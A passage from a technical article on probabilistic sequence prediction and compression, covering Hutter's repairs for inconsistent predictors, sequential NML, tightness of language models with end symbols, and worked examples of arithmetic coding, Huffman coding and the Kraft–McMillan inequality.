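Now let $n$ be even and let every symbol be a 1. The distribution $q_n$ gives each symbol 2/3. The predictor gives 2/3 in only half the rounds and 1/3 in the other half, and loses one extra bit in each of those. For general $n$ the extra loss is $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor \ln 2$ nats, where the brackets mean rounding down. This equals $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ bits, or 500 bits for a sequence of 1,000 symbols. (Hutter's paper multiplies by $\ln 2$ to turn nats into bits, but the correct step is to divide.)

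That example is artificial, but a practical one comes from ideas similar to those behind Laplace's rule. Hutter derives the rule by spreading probability evenly over the possible numbers of ones, then evenly over the orders for each number. Eight flips can contain zero to eight ones, so each count has probability 1/9. Seven ones and a zero can come in eight orders, so 11101111 again has probability 1/9 × 1/8 = 1/72. Probabilities assigned this way are consistent.

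With larger alphabets, we can add a stage that first spreads probability evenly over the possible combinations of how many symbols occur once, how many occur twice, and so on. The result is not consistent, and normalizing it gives almost exactly the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing suggested to I. J. Good in 1941 for estimating the chance of rare symbols. Normalization adds a loss of at least about 0.43 nats per symbol for alphabets of three or more symbols. For an unlimited alphabet, the added loss approaches one bit per symbol, and the worst sequence is 1223334444 and so on. A different scheme with four stages, by Eric Ristad, is also inconsistent, but normalizing it adds at most $2 \ln n$ nats in total. The sums of the ratios at each step determine how much loss normalization adds.

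Another repair is to define the probability of a short sequence as the total probability under $q_s$ of all its continuations to length $s$, in the limit as $s$ grows. For NML on coin flips, this limit exists and gives the value 0.75 above. It is the forecast of the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, which adds 1/2 to every count where Laplace's rule adds 1. In the alternating example, the forecast keeps switching between 1/3 and 2/3 as $s$ grows, so there is no limit. Even when the limit exists, it can predict badly. Suppose that each $q_n$ predicts the first half of its sequence badly and the second half well. Any given symbol falls in the first half once $n$ is large enough, so the limit predicts every symbol badly.

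The repair with a guarantee is a mixture. Each $q_s$ becomes a full predictor, which uses sums over futures up to length $s$ and some arbitrary predictor afterward. Hutter then averages these predictors with the fixed weights

$$w_s = \frac{1}{(s+1)(s+2)}, \qquad s = 0, 1, 2, \dots,$$

which add up to one. The mixture is consistent. Its probability for a sequence of length $n$ is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of them is $w_n$ times $q_n$'s own probability. The extra loss is therefore at most $\ln(1/w_n)$, which is below $2\ln(n+2)$ nats.

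For 1,000 symbols this bound is about 20 bits, compared with the 500 bits that normalization loses in the alternating example. The bound is weak for short sequences. At length 8 it is 6.5 bits, which is more than the total loss of Laplace's rule on 11101111. If the family is only slightly inconsistent, Hutter suggests putting weight only on the lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which can reduce the extra loss.

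### The cost of computing a good repair

The mixture is easy to define but very hard to compute. Hutter's algorithm for it takes time doubly exponential in the sequence length, and much of this difficulty is unavoidable. Hutter proved that for any time limit of the form $2^{cn}$ steps and any constant $r$, there is a family $q_n$, computable in polynomial time, for which every predictor within the limit has an extra loss of at least $r \ln n$ nats at all large lengths. Taking $r > 2$ shows that no predictor within the limit can match the mixture's guarantee.

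The proof uses families in which each $q_s$ puts all its probability on a single random-looking sequence of length $s$. It is quick to check whether a full sequence is the right one. But to do well at length $s$, a predictor must give a high probability to the first few symbols before it sees the rest, which requires working out the long sequence in advance.

A second result gives a larger lower bound on the extra loss but applies to a narrower case. If a polynomial-time predictor can only query the values of $q_n$ and can't see how they are computed, then for some families its extra loss is at least $(1-\varepsilon)\,n \ln 2$ nats on binary sequences, for any small $\varepsilon$ and all large $n$. That is nearly a bit per symbol, so assigning probability 1/2 to every symbol would do almost as well. Families this bad may be rare, since the one in the proof takes exponential time to evaluate.

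Neither result depends on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Hutter calls the families in the proofs contrived and leaves open whether every quickly computable family has a fast predictor with a more modest guarantee, such as an extra loss of at most $\sqrt{n}$. In practice, people usually avoid the problem by re-estimating the model's parameters after each symbol. The probabilities in each forecast then sum to one by construction, and Hutter notes that this approach often works very well.

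### Sequential NML

When we apply Hutter's normalization to NML, the dividing sums cancel, so the forecast for each possible next symbol is proportional to the best-fit probability of the sequence so far plus that symbol. Roos and Rissanen call this predictor sequentially normalized maximum likelihood, or sequential NML. Each forecast is computed as if that round were the last, so the predictor can be used without fixing the sequence's length in advance.

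After 00, for example, the best-fit probabilities of 000 and 001 are 1 and 4/27, so sequential NML gives another 0 probability $1/(1 + 4/27) = 27/31$. On a run of ones, it gives the next one probability 1/2, 4/5, 27/31 and 256/283 in the first four rounds. Laplace's rule doesn't reach 4/5 until the fourth round.

This confidence is expensive on 11101111. The zero in round 4 has probability 27/283 and costs 3.39 bits, compared with 2.32 under Laplace's rule.

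| Predictor | Total loss on 11101111 (bits) | Worst-case regret over eight flips (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 6.17 | 3.17 |
| Sequential NML | 6.46 | at most 2.31 |
| NML with horizon 8 | 6.43 | 2.09 |

Normalization works well here, although it failed badly on the alternating coin. Takimoto and Warmuth proved that sequential NML's regret on $n$ coin flips never exceeds $\tfrac12\ln(n+1) + \tfrac12$ nats. Laplace's rule has lower loss than both NML predictors on 11101111, but its worst-case regret, which occurs when all the symbols are identical, is higher than theirs.

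Rissanen and Roos, in *Conditional NML Universal Models*, compared the methods on sequences of 30 flips. The methods had about the same loss per symbol except when nearly all the flips had the same outcome. On those sequences, sequential NML had the lowest loss, lower even than the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule. These sequences matter most for compression because a code can shorten them a lot. Laplace's rule had the smallest regret on most other sequences, but Rissanen and Roos considered that a minor advantage because those sequences can't be compressed much.

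A drawback of sequential NML, which Laplace's rule avoids, is that its probability for a sequence can depend on the order of the symbols. It gives 001 the probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac45\cdot\tfrac{4}{31} = \tfrac{8}{155}$, or 0.0516, but it gives 010 only $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac15\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac1{20}$. Both contain two zeros and a one, so every member of the class gives them the same probability.

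### When the best predictor needs no horizon

Looking one step ahead is sometimes as good as looking to the end of the sequence. Suppose the data are real numbers from a normal distribution with known variance and unknown mean. Plain NML doesn't exist for this model, because the best-fitting mean for a single observation is the observation itself. Every possible value therefore has the same best-fit density, and the integral of that density over the number line is infinite. The usual remedy is conditional NML, which takes the first observation as given and normalizes only over the later ones.

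Conditional NML then forecasts the second observation with a normal distribution centered on the first, with twice the model's variance. If the horizon is three observations instead of two, we also integrate over the third. This multiplies the density by the same factor for every value of the second observation, so the factor cancels and the forecast doesn't change. For coins, the factors differed (31/27 and 32/27), so the forecast did change with the horizon.

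Bartlett, Grünwald and colleagues (2013), in *Horizon-Independent Optimal Prediction with Log-Loss in Exponential Families*, worked out how common this is. They studied one-parameter exponential families, a broad group that includes coin flips and the normal, Poisson and Gamma distributions. Earlier work had shown that, in such a family, three conditions stand or fall together:

- Conditional NML doesn't depend on the horizon.
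- Sequential NML gives the same probability to a sequence in any order.
- Both predictors equal the Bayesian mixture with Jeffreys prior, a standard prior that is built from how sharply the data can distinguish nearby parameter values.

Bartlett and colleagues proved that only three families qualify, apart from smooth one-to-one transformations of them, such as the Pareto and Rayleigh distributions. The three are the normal distribution with known variance, the Gamma distribution with a fixed shape, and the Tweedie distribution of order 3/2, in which each value is a sum of a random number of exponentially distributed amounts. Coin flips and Poisson counts don't qualify.

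In all three families, the sum that plain NML requires is infinite, so wherever plain NML exists in this group, it depends on the horizon. Bartlett and colleagues conjectured that the same holds for every model.

Kotłowski and Grünwald showed that sequential NML, which ignores the horizon $n$, stays within a constant of the optimum for general exponential families, so the extra loss doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. Watanabe and Roos (2015), in *Achievability of Asymptotic Minimax Regret by Horizon-Dependent and Horizon-Independent Strategies*, showed that for sequences over a finite alphabet, no predictor that ignores the horizon can bring its worst-case regret arbitrarily close to the best possible value as the sequence grows, but a mixture whose prior depends on $n$ in a simple way can. *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) extends such results to curved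 exponential families, a wider group of models, using a mixture whose weights also change with $n$.

Short-sighted prediction works unusually well under log-loss. *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon* (2013) considers a game in which a learner divides its weight between two experts, each with a loss between 0 and 1 in every round. If the learner always plays as if the current round were the last, an opponent who makes the experts fail in turn can force a regret of $T/4$ after $T$ rounds. The regret per round then stays at $1/4$, whereas sequential NML's regret per symbol shrinks to zero.

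Each symbol may come with side information, such as a patient's age before a diagnosis. Ordinary NML is optimal if all the side information is known in advance, but the predictor needs another method if later side information can depend on earlier outcomes. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) lists sequential NML and a newer variant, contextual NML, which Liu, Attias and Roy introduced in 2024. Contextual NML has an optimality guarantee similar to that of NML.

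### Sequences that end

A coin can be flipped forever, but a sentence stops. To give probabilities to strings of every finite length, language models add an end symbol to the alphabet. The probability of the complete string $x$ is then

$$Q(x \text{ and then stop}) = Q(\text{end} \mid x)\,\prod_{t=1}^{n} Q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A string of $n$ symbols therefore has $n+1$ log-losses, with the last one for stopping. The probability that a string begins with $x$ equals the probability that it is exactly $x$ plus the probabilities that it begins with each one-symbol extension $xa$. The end symbol counts as one more extension, so any predictor with an end symbol satisfies the consistency condition.

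Consistency doesn't guarantee that the strings end. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, notes that the next-step forecasts give a probability distribution on finite strings if and only if the model stops with probability one. Such a model is "tight". Otherwise, endless sequences have positive probability, and the probabilities of the finite strings add up to less than one. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) explains that this can happen when we begin with the forecasts, but not when we derive them from a distribution over finite strings.

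Du and colleagues give a simple example with the symbols $a$ and $b$. At the start, and after every $a$, the model continues with $a$ with probability 0.7, switches to $b$ with probability 0.2, and stops with probability 0.1. After a $b$ it produces $b$ forever. The only finite strings with positive probability are runs of $a$, and their total is

$$0.1 + 0.7\cdot 0.1 + 0.7^2\cdot 0.1 + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1-0.7} = \frac13.$$

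The other two thirds of the probability leaks, which raises the model's log-loss. A model that never produces $b$ and stops with probability 0.3 gives every run of $a$ three times as much probability, which lowers its loss on each of these strings by $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

The leak occurs here because the model can't stop once it has produced a $b$. But a model can leak even if it has a positive chance of stopping at every step. In another example from Du and colleagues, a small recurrent neural network stops after $t$ symbols with probability $1/(e^t+1)$. This is 1/2 at the start and 0.27 after one symbol, and it then shrinks so quickly that the probabilities of all finite strings add up to only about 0.702. A model can also be tight without a positive chance of stopping at every step, for example if it stops with probability 0.1 at every second step and never in between.

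The model is tight if and only if the chance of stopping at step $t$, given that the string has lasted that long, reaches 1 at some step or has an infinite sum over all steps. This is because the probability of never stopping is the product of the chances of continuing, which is zero exactly in these two cases. For example, if the chance of stopping at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, the sum is infinite and the model is tight. The probability of lasting at least $n$ symbols is then $1/(n+1)$. These probabilities also have an infinite sum, so the average length is infinite even though the string ends with probability 1.

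*BEAVER* (2025), which presents a verifier for language models, proves that if a model is tight, meaning that generation ends with probability one, the probabilities of the complete strings that extend an unfinished string $s$ add up to the probability of $s$, as they do when the length is fixed. The proof splits the probability of $s$ into the strings that have ended by step $n$ and those that haven't. The second part is at most the probability that generation lasts $n$ steps, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. Practical systems usually impose a maximum length, at which the second part is exactly zero.

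Du and colleagues proved that transformers, the kind of network behind current large language models, can't leak probability if the number of layers is fixed. However long the text, the network's internal vectors stay within a bounded region. The probability of the end symbol is a continuous function of those vectors and is always positive, so it can't fall below some positive constant, and its sum over all steps is infinite. The same argument covers recurrent networks with bounded activation functions, but not those with the ReLU function, which has no upper limit and produced the leak of 0.298 above. Models based on word counts are tight if their probabilities are the plain frequencies in a training text, because every sentence in that text ended.

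The proof for transformers applies to the probabilities that the network itself assigns. Many systems change these probabilities before choosing a token. Nucleus sampling, for example, discards the least likely tokens at each step, and if the end symbol is always among the discarded tokens, the text never stops.

A tight model can still have an infinite expected log-loss. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) gives an example with a single symbol, in which the string of $t$ copies has probability

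$$\frac{1}{\log_2(t+1)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(t+2)}.$$

When we add these up, each negative term cancels the next positive one and only $1/\log_2 2 = 1$ remains, so the model is tight. But the probabilities shrink so slowly that about 5% of the strings have more than a million symbols. Every string has a finite loss under this model, but the entropy is infinite, so the average loss over strings is infinite even for a predictor that knows the true distribution exactly.

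## How does arithmetic coding turn predictions into a file?

Laplace's rule gives the sequence 11101111 a total log-loss of 6.17 bits, but a file must contain a whole number of bits. Arithmetic coding represents the entire sequence as one binary number between 0 and 1, which needs fewer than two bits more than the total log-loss, however long the sequence is. Any predictor works, as long as the sender and the receiver both run it.

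### The encoder

The encoder keeps an interval of numbers, which starts as [0, 1), meaning every number from 0 up to but not including 1. For each symbol of the sequence it takes these steps:

1. Get the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol, given the symbols so far.
2. Split the interval into one part for each possible symbol, in a fixed order, with widths proportional to those probabilities.
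3. Keep the part that belongs to the symbol that occurred.

After the last symbol, the encoder writes enough binary digits to identify the final interval. The table shows these steps for the sequence 11101111 under Laplace's rule, using the lower part of each split for a zero and the upper part for a one.

| Round | Probability of a zero | Split point | Symbol | Interval kept | Width | Binary digits settled |
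|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5000 | 1 | [0.5000, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.6667 | 1 | [0.6667, 1) | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.7500 | 1 | [0.7500, 1) | 1/4 | 11 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.8000 | 0 | [0.7500, 0.8000) | 1/20 | 1100 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 0.7667 | 1 | [0.7667, 0.8000) | 1/30 | 1100 |
| 6 | 2/7 | 0.7762 | 1 | [0.7762, 0.8000) | 1/42 | 1100 |
| 7 | 1/4 | 0.7821 | 1 | [0.7821, 0.8000) | 1/56 | 11001 |
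| 8 | 2/9 | 0.7861 | 1 | [0.7861, 0.8000) | 1/72 | 11001 |

The interval starts with width 1, and each round multiplies its width by the predicted probability of the symbol that occurred. By the chain rule, the width after each round is the probability of the sequence so far, so the final width is exactly $Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. The zero in round 4 had a predicted probability of only 1/5, so it shrinks the interval to a fifth of its previous width.

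### Why fewer than two extra bits are enough

A string of $\ell$ bits, written after a binary point, stands for all the numbers that begin with those digits. The string 1 stands for [0.5, 1) and the string 11 for [0.75, 1). The interval for $\ell$ bits has width $2^{-\ell}$, and the encoder needs one that lies entirely inside its final interval. For 11101111 the string 1100101 works, because it stands for [0.7891, 0.7969). No six-bit string works, because its interval would have width 1/64, and the final interval is only 1/72 wide. The codeword therefore has 7 bits, compared with an ideal length of 6.17 bits and 8 bits for the raw sequence.

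For the general case, let the final interval start at $a$ and have width $w = Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, and choose

$$\ell = \lceil \log_2(1/w) \rceil + 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Then $2^{-\ell}$ is at most $w/2$. The intervals of the $\ell$-bit strings lie end to end across [0, 1), so one of them starts at $a$ or less than $2^{-\ell}$ above it. That one ends less than $2\cdot 2^{-\ell}$ above $a$, and $2\cdot 2^{-\ell} \le w$, so it fits. Since rounding up adds less than 1, the codeword is shorter than $\log_2(1/w) + 2$ bits.

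Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, avoid the search by using the first $\ell$ binary digits of the interval's midpoint as the codeword. For 11101111, the midpoint is 0.7931 and this rule gives 11001011, which has 8 bits. The codeword found above is the first seven of these bits, so the rule uses one bit more than necessary here.

The code is also prefix-free for sequences of the same length. Two different sequences get separate subintervals at the first symbol where they differ, so their final intervals don't overlap. If one codeword were the beginning of another, the longer codeword's interval would lie inside the shorter one's, and the two sequences' final intervals would overlap.

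Some accounts, such as Said's *Introduction to Arithmetic Coding* (2004), give a smaller overhead because they count only the bits needed to write down a single number in the final interval. This takes at most $\lceil \log_2(1/w) \rceil$ bits, and often fewer after dropping zeros from the end. For 11101111, the six bits 110011 are enough, since they represent 0.7969, and this is shorter than the ideal length of 6.17 bits. This works only if something else marks the end of the file, so that the decoder can fill in zeros. If another message follows and starts with a 1, the number rises to at least 0.8047, which is above the split point in round 4, and the decoder produces a one there instead of a zero. The codeword 1100101 decodes correctly whatever bits follow.

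### The decoder

The decoder starts from [0, 1), runs the same predictor and makes the same splits. It treats 1100101 as the number 0.7891 and checks which part contains it at each split. The first split is at 0.5, and 0.7891 lies above it, so the first symbol is a one. Laplace's rule then assigns probability 1/3 to a zero, which puts the next split at 0.6667, so the second symbol is also a one. The third split is at 0.75, so the third symbol is a one as well. The fourth is at 0.80, so the fourth symbol is a zero. After 1110 the rule again assigns probability 1/3 to a zero, which puts the split at 0.7667, so the fifth symbol is a one.

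The file doesn't store the probabilities, because the decoder recomputes each forecast from the symbols it has already recovered. If the predictor broke Dawid's "no peeping" rule by using a symbol to forecast itself, nobody could decode the file.

The decoder can start before it has the whole file. The first bit of 1100101 determines the first symbol, and the second bit determines the next two. The next three bits determine no further symbols, because the numbers that begin with 11001 lie on both sides of 0.80. The sixth bit determines the zero and the two ones after it, and the seventh determines the last two symbols. Savari and Gallager (1992), in *Arithmetic Coding for Finite-State Noiseless Channels*, proved that for a source of independent symbols with fixed probabilities, the average delay between encoder and decoder stays below a fixed bound, however long the message is.

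With a larger alphabet, each split has more parts. *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression* (Witten, Neal and Cleary, 1987) encodes the message "eaii!" with fixed probabilities of 0.3 for e, 0.2 each for a and o, and 0.1 each for i, u and the exclamation mark. The interval shrinks to [0.2, 0.5), then [0.2, 0.26), and finally, after all five symbols, to [0.23354, 0.2336). Its width of 0.00006 corresponds to 14.0 bits. A predictor that treated all six symbols as equally likely would need only 12.9 bits, so a poor forecast can make a file longer than a uniform one would. The coder reproduces the message exactly in both cases, because the quality of the predictor affects only the length.

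### Coding one symbol at a time

Huffman coding, published in 1952, is the older and better-known method. It gives each symbol its own codeword by repeatedly merging the two least probable symbols into one, and no code that assigns a separate codeword to each symbol has a shorter average length. The earlier four-letter code (0, 10, 110 and 111) is a Huffman code, and its lengths match the log-losses exactly because every probability is a power of 1/2. With other probabilities, a Huffman code can waste up to a bit per symbol.

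A Huffman code for single symbols wastes the most bits when one symbol is almost certain. Suppose a source produces independent zeros and ones with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. Its entropy is 0.081 bits per symbol, but no codeword can be shorter than 1 bit, so the Huffman code uses 1,000 bits for 1,000 symbols. An arithmetic coder with the right probabilities uses fewer than 83 bits on average.

Huffman coding can narrow the gap by treating blocks of symbols as single symbols. Coding pairs reduces the average code length to 0.515 bits per symbol. Blocks of ten need a table of 1,024 codewords and still use at least 0.1 bits per symbol, since each block takes at least one bit. Blocks of twenty need more than a million codewords.

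Arithmetic coding avoids the waste because it rounds once, at the end. The overhead of less than 2 bits is up to a quarter of a bit per symbol for a sequence of eight, but at most 0.002 bits per symbol for a thousand. Take any sequence of 875 ones and 125 zeros. Laplace's rule loses 548.8 bits on it, so the codeword has at most 550 bits and fits in 69 bytes, compared with 125 bytes for the raw sequence. (The codeword for 11101111 fills one byte, as the raw sequence does, so nobody would gain by compressing it.)

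Witten and colleagues compared arithmetic coding with Huffman coding on files of 100,000 bytes, using predictors that learn the frequency of each character as they go. The compressed sizes were nearly equal on English text, at 57,718 bytes for arithmetic coding and 57,781 for Huffman coding. On a file that repeated "aaaabaaaac", arithmetic coding produced 12,092 bytes and Huffman coding 16,257. The letter a makes up four fifths of that file, so its ideal length is about a third of a bit, but Huffman coding must use a whole bit for it. Arithmetic coding's advantage therefore grows as predictors improve, because a good predictor often gives the next symbol a probability near 1.

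### Only one path through the tree

Shannon described a code for whole messages in 1948, with an even smaller overhead. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains how it works. The encoder lists all possible messages from most to least probable. The codeword for a message with probability $w$ is the first $\lceil \log_2(1/w) \rceil$ binary digits of the total probability of the messages above it in the list, so it is less than one bit longer than the ideal $\log_2(1/w)$. Because the list is sorted by probability, later codewords are never shorter than earlier ones, which makes the code prefix-free.

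The trouble is the list. For binary sequences of length 1,000 it has $2^{1000}$ entries. Arithmetic coding uses alphabetical order instead, which raises the maximum overhead from one bit to two but makes the list unnecessary. The start of the final interval is the total probability of all the sequences that come earlier in the alphabet, and Mazor and colleagues show how to add it up by the position where each of them first departs from the actual sequence. For 11101111 the sum is

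$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{20}\cdot\tfrac13 + \tfrac1{30}\cdot\tfrac27 + \tfrac1{42}\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{56}\cdot\tfrac29 = 0.7861.$$

The first term covers all the sequences that begin with 0, the second those that begin with 10, and so on. Round 4 adds nothing because its symbol is 0, and no symbol comes before 0. The coder computes all of these numbers from the forecasts the predictor makes along the actual sequence, so it needs 8 forecasts instead of 256 probabilities for a sequence of 8 symbols, and 1,000 forecasts instead of $2^{1000}$ probabilities for a sequence of 1,000.

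A model that forecasts the next symbol is therefore more useful for compression than one that can only generate realistic data. Goldberg and colleagues point out that a program that only produces samples may offer no fast way to compute the probability of a particular string. Under a plausible assumption in complexity theory (SZK ≠ BPP), some sources that are easy to sample from have no fast encoder whose average output length is close to their entropy.

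### Zero probabilities and the end of the message

If the predictor gives a symbol probability 0 and the symbol then occurs, the interval shrinks to zero width and no codeword exists, which corresponds to an infinite log-loss. Witten and colleagues avoid this by starting every count at one, which extends Laplace's rule to a larger alphabet.

Howard and Vitter (1992), in *Analysis of Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression*, calculated how many bits this safeguard adds by comparing the one-pass coder with one that reads the file twice. The two-pass coder first sends the exact count of each symbol, treating all possible sets of counts as equally likely. It then encodes the file with those counts, subtracting one from a symbol's count each time it appears. These are the two stages of Hutter's derivation of Laplace's rule, so the total ideal length is the same as for the one-pass coder that starts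 its counts at one. The one-pass coder also uses bits to describe the counts, but spreads those bits over the file. For a file of 100,000 bytes, the description takes about 2,560 bits, or 320 bytes.

The decoder must also be able to tell when to stop. The number 0.7891 doesn't mark the eighth symbol as the last, so the decoder could go on splitting the interval and producing symbols forever. When sequences have different lengths, one sequence's codeword can also be the beginning of another's. For example, the sequence 111 has the interval [0.75, 1) and the codeword 11, which is the beginning of the eight-symbol sequence's codeword, 1100101.

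One solution is to send the length first. Howard and Vitter say this takes between $\log_2 t$ and $2\log_2 t$ bits for a file of $t$ symbols, so for eight symbols it would take at least three bits, more than the one bit saved. The other is to add an end symbol, as language models do, and give it a small probability at every step. This slightly narrows the other symbols' intervals at each step and adds a larger loss when the end symbol finally occurs. By Howard and Vitter's bound, ending a typical file of 100,000 symbols this way adds fewer than 41 bits, including those needed to fill the last byte.

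### Coders with limited precision

The final interval for the 1,000-symbol sequence is about $2^{-549}$ wide, too narrow for ordinary computer arithmetic. Practical coders therefore write out each binary digit as soon as every number in the interval shares it, then magnify the remaining range. After round 7 in the example, every number in the interval begins with 11001. The encoder has written those five bits and stretched [0.78125, 0.8125), the range of numbers that begin with them, to fill [0, 1). On this scale, the current interval is [0.029, 0.6), and the last symbol narrows it to [0.156, 0.6).

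In the coder of Witten and colleagues, the magnified interval always contains all of the second quarter, [0.25, 0.5), or all of the third, [0.5, 0.75), so the encoder can finish the message with two more bits, 01 for the second quarter or 10 for the third. Here the interval contains the second quarter, so the encoder adds 01, which again gives 1100101.

Magnification can stall when the interval shrinks around the midpoint. In Savari and Gallager's example, three symbols are equally likely and the message contains a long run of the middle one. The interval always contains numbers on both sides of 0.5, so the first bit stays undecided, and eventually the interval is too narrow to split. Witten and colleagues noticed that if the interval lies between 0.25 and 0.75, the next two bits must be 01 or 10. Their encoder magnifies the middle half at once and records that the next bit it writes must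 be followed by its opposite.

Their program stores the ends of the interval as 16-bit integers and caps the total of the symbol counts at 16,383. The magnified interval always covers more than a quarter of the 65,536 available integers, so every symbol with a count of at least one gets at least one integer. When the total reaches the cap, the program halves the counts, rounding up so that none falls to zero. For files of 100,000 to a million bytes, halving made the output less than 0.25% longer. It can also improve compression, because it gives recent symbols more weight.

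In measurements, rounding the interval's ends to integers added about 0.0001 bits per symbol. Howard and Vitter noted that rounding could in principle add a whole bit to the code for a rare symbol, but proved that with a slightly modified coder it adds at most about 0.0001 bits per symbol, averaged over a file.

Said explains that rounding adds little to the file's length because a coder that splits intervals inexactly is equivalent to an exact coder with slightly different probabilities. If the relative error in those probabilities is at most $\varepsilon$, rounding adds at most about $1.4\varepsilon$ bits per symbol on average, or 0.00014 bits with four accurate digits. The decoder must round in exactly the same way as the encoder, or it will decode the message incorrectly.

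### From Elias to working programs

Peter Elias had the idea of narrowing an interval symbol by symbol in the early 1960s, and Abramson's textbook described it briefly in 1963. Savari and Gallager, who trace this history, credit Jelinek with a fuller account in 1968, in which he also showed that Elias's version needs arithmetic of unlimited precision for long messages. Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco introduced the first methods without that problem in 1976. According to its abstract, Rissanen's method needs no blocks, and its code length per symbol can approach the entropy. However, it recovered the symbols in reverse order, so the decoder had to wait for the end of the message. Pasco's version, in his Stanford doctoral thesis, recovers them in their original order.

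People were slow to adopt arithmetic coding. *Arithmetic Coding Revisited* (1998) reports that through the 1970s and early 1980s they saw it as more of a curiosity than a practical technique. Said blames the heavy computation it required of early computers, patents on the most efficient versions, and explanations that were hard to follow. In 1987, Witten and colleagues tried to make the method easier to understand by publishing a complete program in C, with the predictor in a separate module so that users could replace it without changing the coder.

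## Does every lossless compressor contain a predictor?

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. Conversely, every lossless compressor defines a probability for each sequence, and if the compressed file marks its own end, the log-loss under those probabilities never exceeds the file's length in bits. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2001), in *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors*, therefore call prediction under log-loss "formally equivalent" to sequential coding. However, turning these probabilities into next-step predictions can take far longer than running the compressor, and whether a fast method exists can depend on an unsolved problem in cryptography.

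### The Kraft–McMillan inequality

No code can give every message a short codeword. For a prefix-free code, we can find the limit by tossing a fair coin repeatedly and writing down the results as bits. The chance that the bits begin with a particular codeword of length $\ell$ is $2^{-\ell}$. They can't begin with two different codewords, because the shorter one would then be the beginning of the longer one. The events exclude each other, so their chances add up to at most 1:

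$$\sum_x 2^{-\ell(x)} \le 1,$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the length of the codeword for $x$. Leon Kraft published this inequality in 1949. For the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 the sum is exactly 1, so none of them can become shorter unless another becomes longer.

Some codes can be decoded without being prefix-free. Reversing each codeword gives 0, 01, 011 and 111. Here 0 is the beginning of 01, but a decoder that reads the whole string from the end can still recover the message. A code is uniquely decodable when no string of bits splits into codewords in two different ways. In 1956 Brockway McMillan proved that all such codes obey Kraft's inequality, so dropping the prefix-free requirement never allows a better set of codeword lengths.

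Jack Karush found a short proof in 1961. Let $Z$ be the sum and $L$ the length of the longest codeword. Expanding $Z^m$ gives one term, $2^{-k}$, for each list of $m$ codewords with total length $k$. Different lists produce different strings, so at most $2^k$ lists have total length $k$, and together they contribute at most 1. The total length is at most $mL$, so $Z^m \le mL$ for every $m$. If $Z$ were greater than 1, $Z^m$ would eventually exceed $mL$. For example, with $Z = 1.1$, $L = 10$ and $m = 100$, $Z^m$ is about 13,781 but $mL$ is 1,000.

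### The distribution that a code defines

Dividing by the sum $Z$ turns the code lengths into probabilities:

$$Q(x) = \frac{2^{-\ell(x)}}{Z}, \qquad -\log_2 Q(x) = \ell(x) + \log_2 Z.$$

Since $Z$ is at most 1, its logarithm is zero or negative, and the log-loss is at most $\ell(x)$ on every sequence.

We can test this on the code that Mazor and colleagues build from interval midpoints. It gives a sequence of probability $w$ a codeword of $\lceil \log_2(1/w) \rceil + 1$ bits. The table applies the code to all 256 binary sequences of length eight, using the probabilities that Laplace's rule assigns them.

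| Ones in the sequence | Number of sequences | Probability under Laplace's rule | Codeword length (bits) | Probability the code defines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 2 | 0.1111 | 5 | 0.0827 |
| 1 or 7 | 16 | 0.0139 | 8 | 0.0103 |
| 2 or 6 | 56 | 0.0040 | 9 | 0.0052 |
| 3 or 5 | 112 | 0.0020 | 10 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.0016 | 11 | 0.0013 |

Here $Z$ is 0.378 and $\log_2 Z$ is −1.40. The codeword for 11101111 has 8 bits, so the code's distribution has a log-loss of 8 − 1.40 = 6.60 bits on that string, compared with 6.17 for Laplace's rule.

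Goldberg and colleagues give an exact formula for how good the resulting distribution is when the data come from a true distribution P. They measure the error by the KL divergence, which is the expected extra log-loss of Q over P:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)] - H(P)\big) + \log_2 Z.$$

The formula follows from subtracting P's expected log-loss, $H(P)$, from Q's, which is $\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)] + \log_2 Z$. For a uniquely decodable code, $\log_2 Z$ is at most zero, so the predictor's expected extra loss is at most the number of bits by which the code's expected length exceeds the entropy.

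Suppose that Laplace's rule is the true distribution in the table. The average codeword is then 8.33 bits long, which is 1.46 bits more than the entropy of 6.88 bits. But the KL divergence from Laplace's rule to the code's normalized distribution is only 0.05 bits, because most of the excess is spread about equally over all codewords and dividing by $Z$ removes it.

The formula also covers compressors that aren't uniquely decodable. If a computer stores the size of each file separately, a compressor can use any set of different bit strings, including the empty one. Giving the 256 sequences the 256 shortest strings makes $Z$ slightly more than 8, because each length from 0 to 7 contributes exactly 1. The log-loss is then about 3 bits *more* than the compressed file's length. $Z$ can't exceed the number of possible file lengths, so the difference is less than 30 bits for compressed files of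 up to a billion bits.

Summing the probabilities of all continuations would turn the code's distribution into next-step predictions, but long sequences have too many continuations to sum, so a practical method needs a shortcut.

### Predicting with a general-purpose compressor

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling is Compression*, used a simple shortcut. Compress the sequence so far, then compress it again with each possible next symbol added, and favor the symbols that lengthen the file least. The weight of a symbol $a$ after the sequence $x$ is

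$$2^{-(\ell(xa) - \ell(x))},$$

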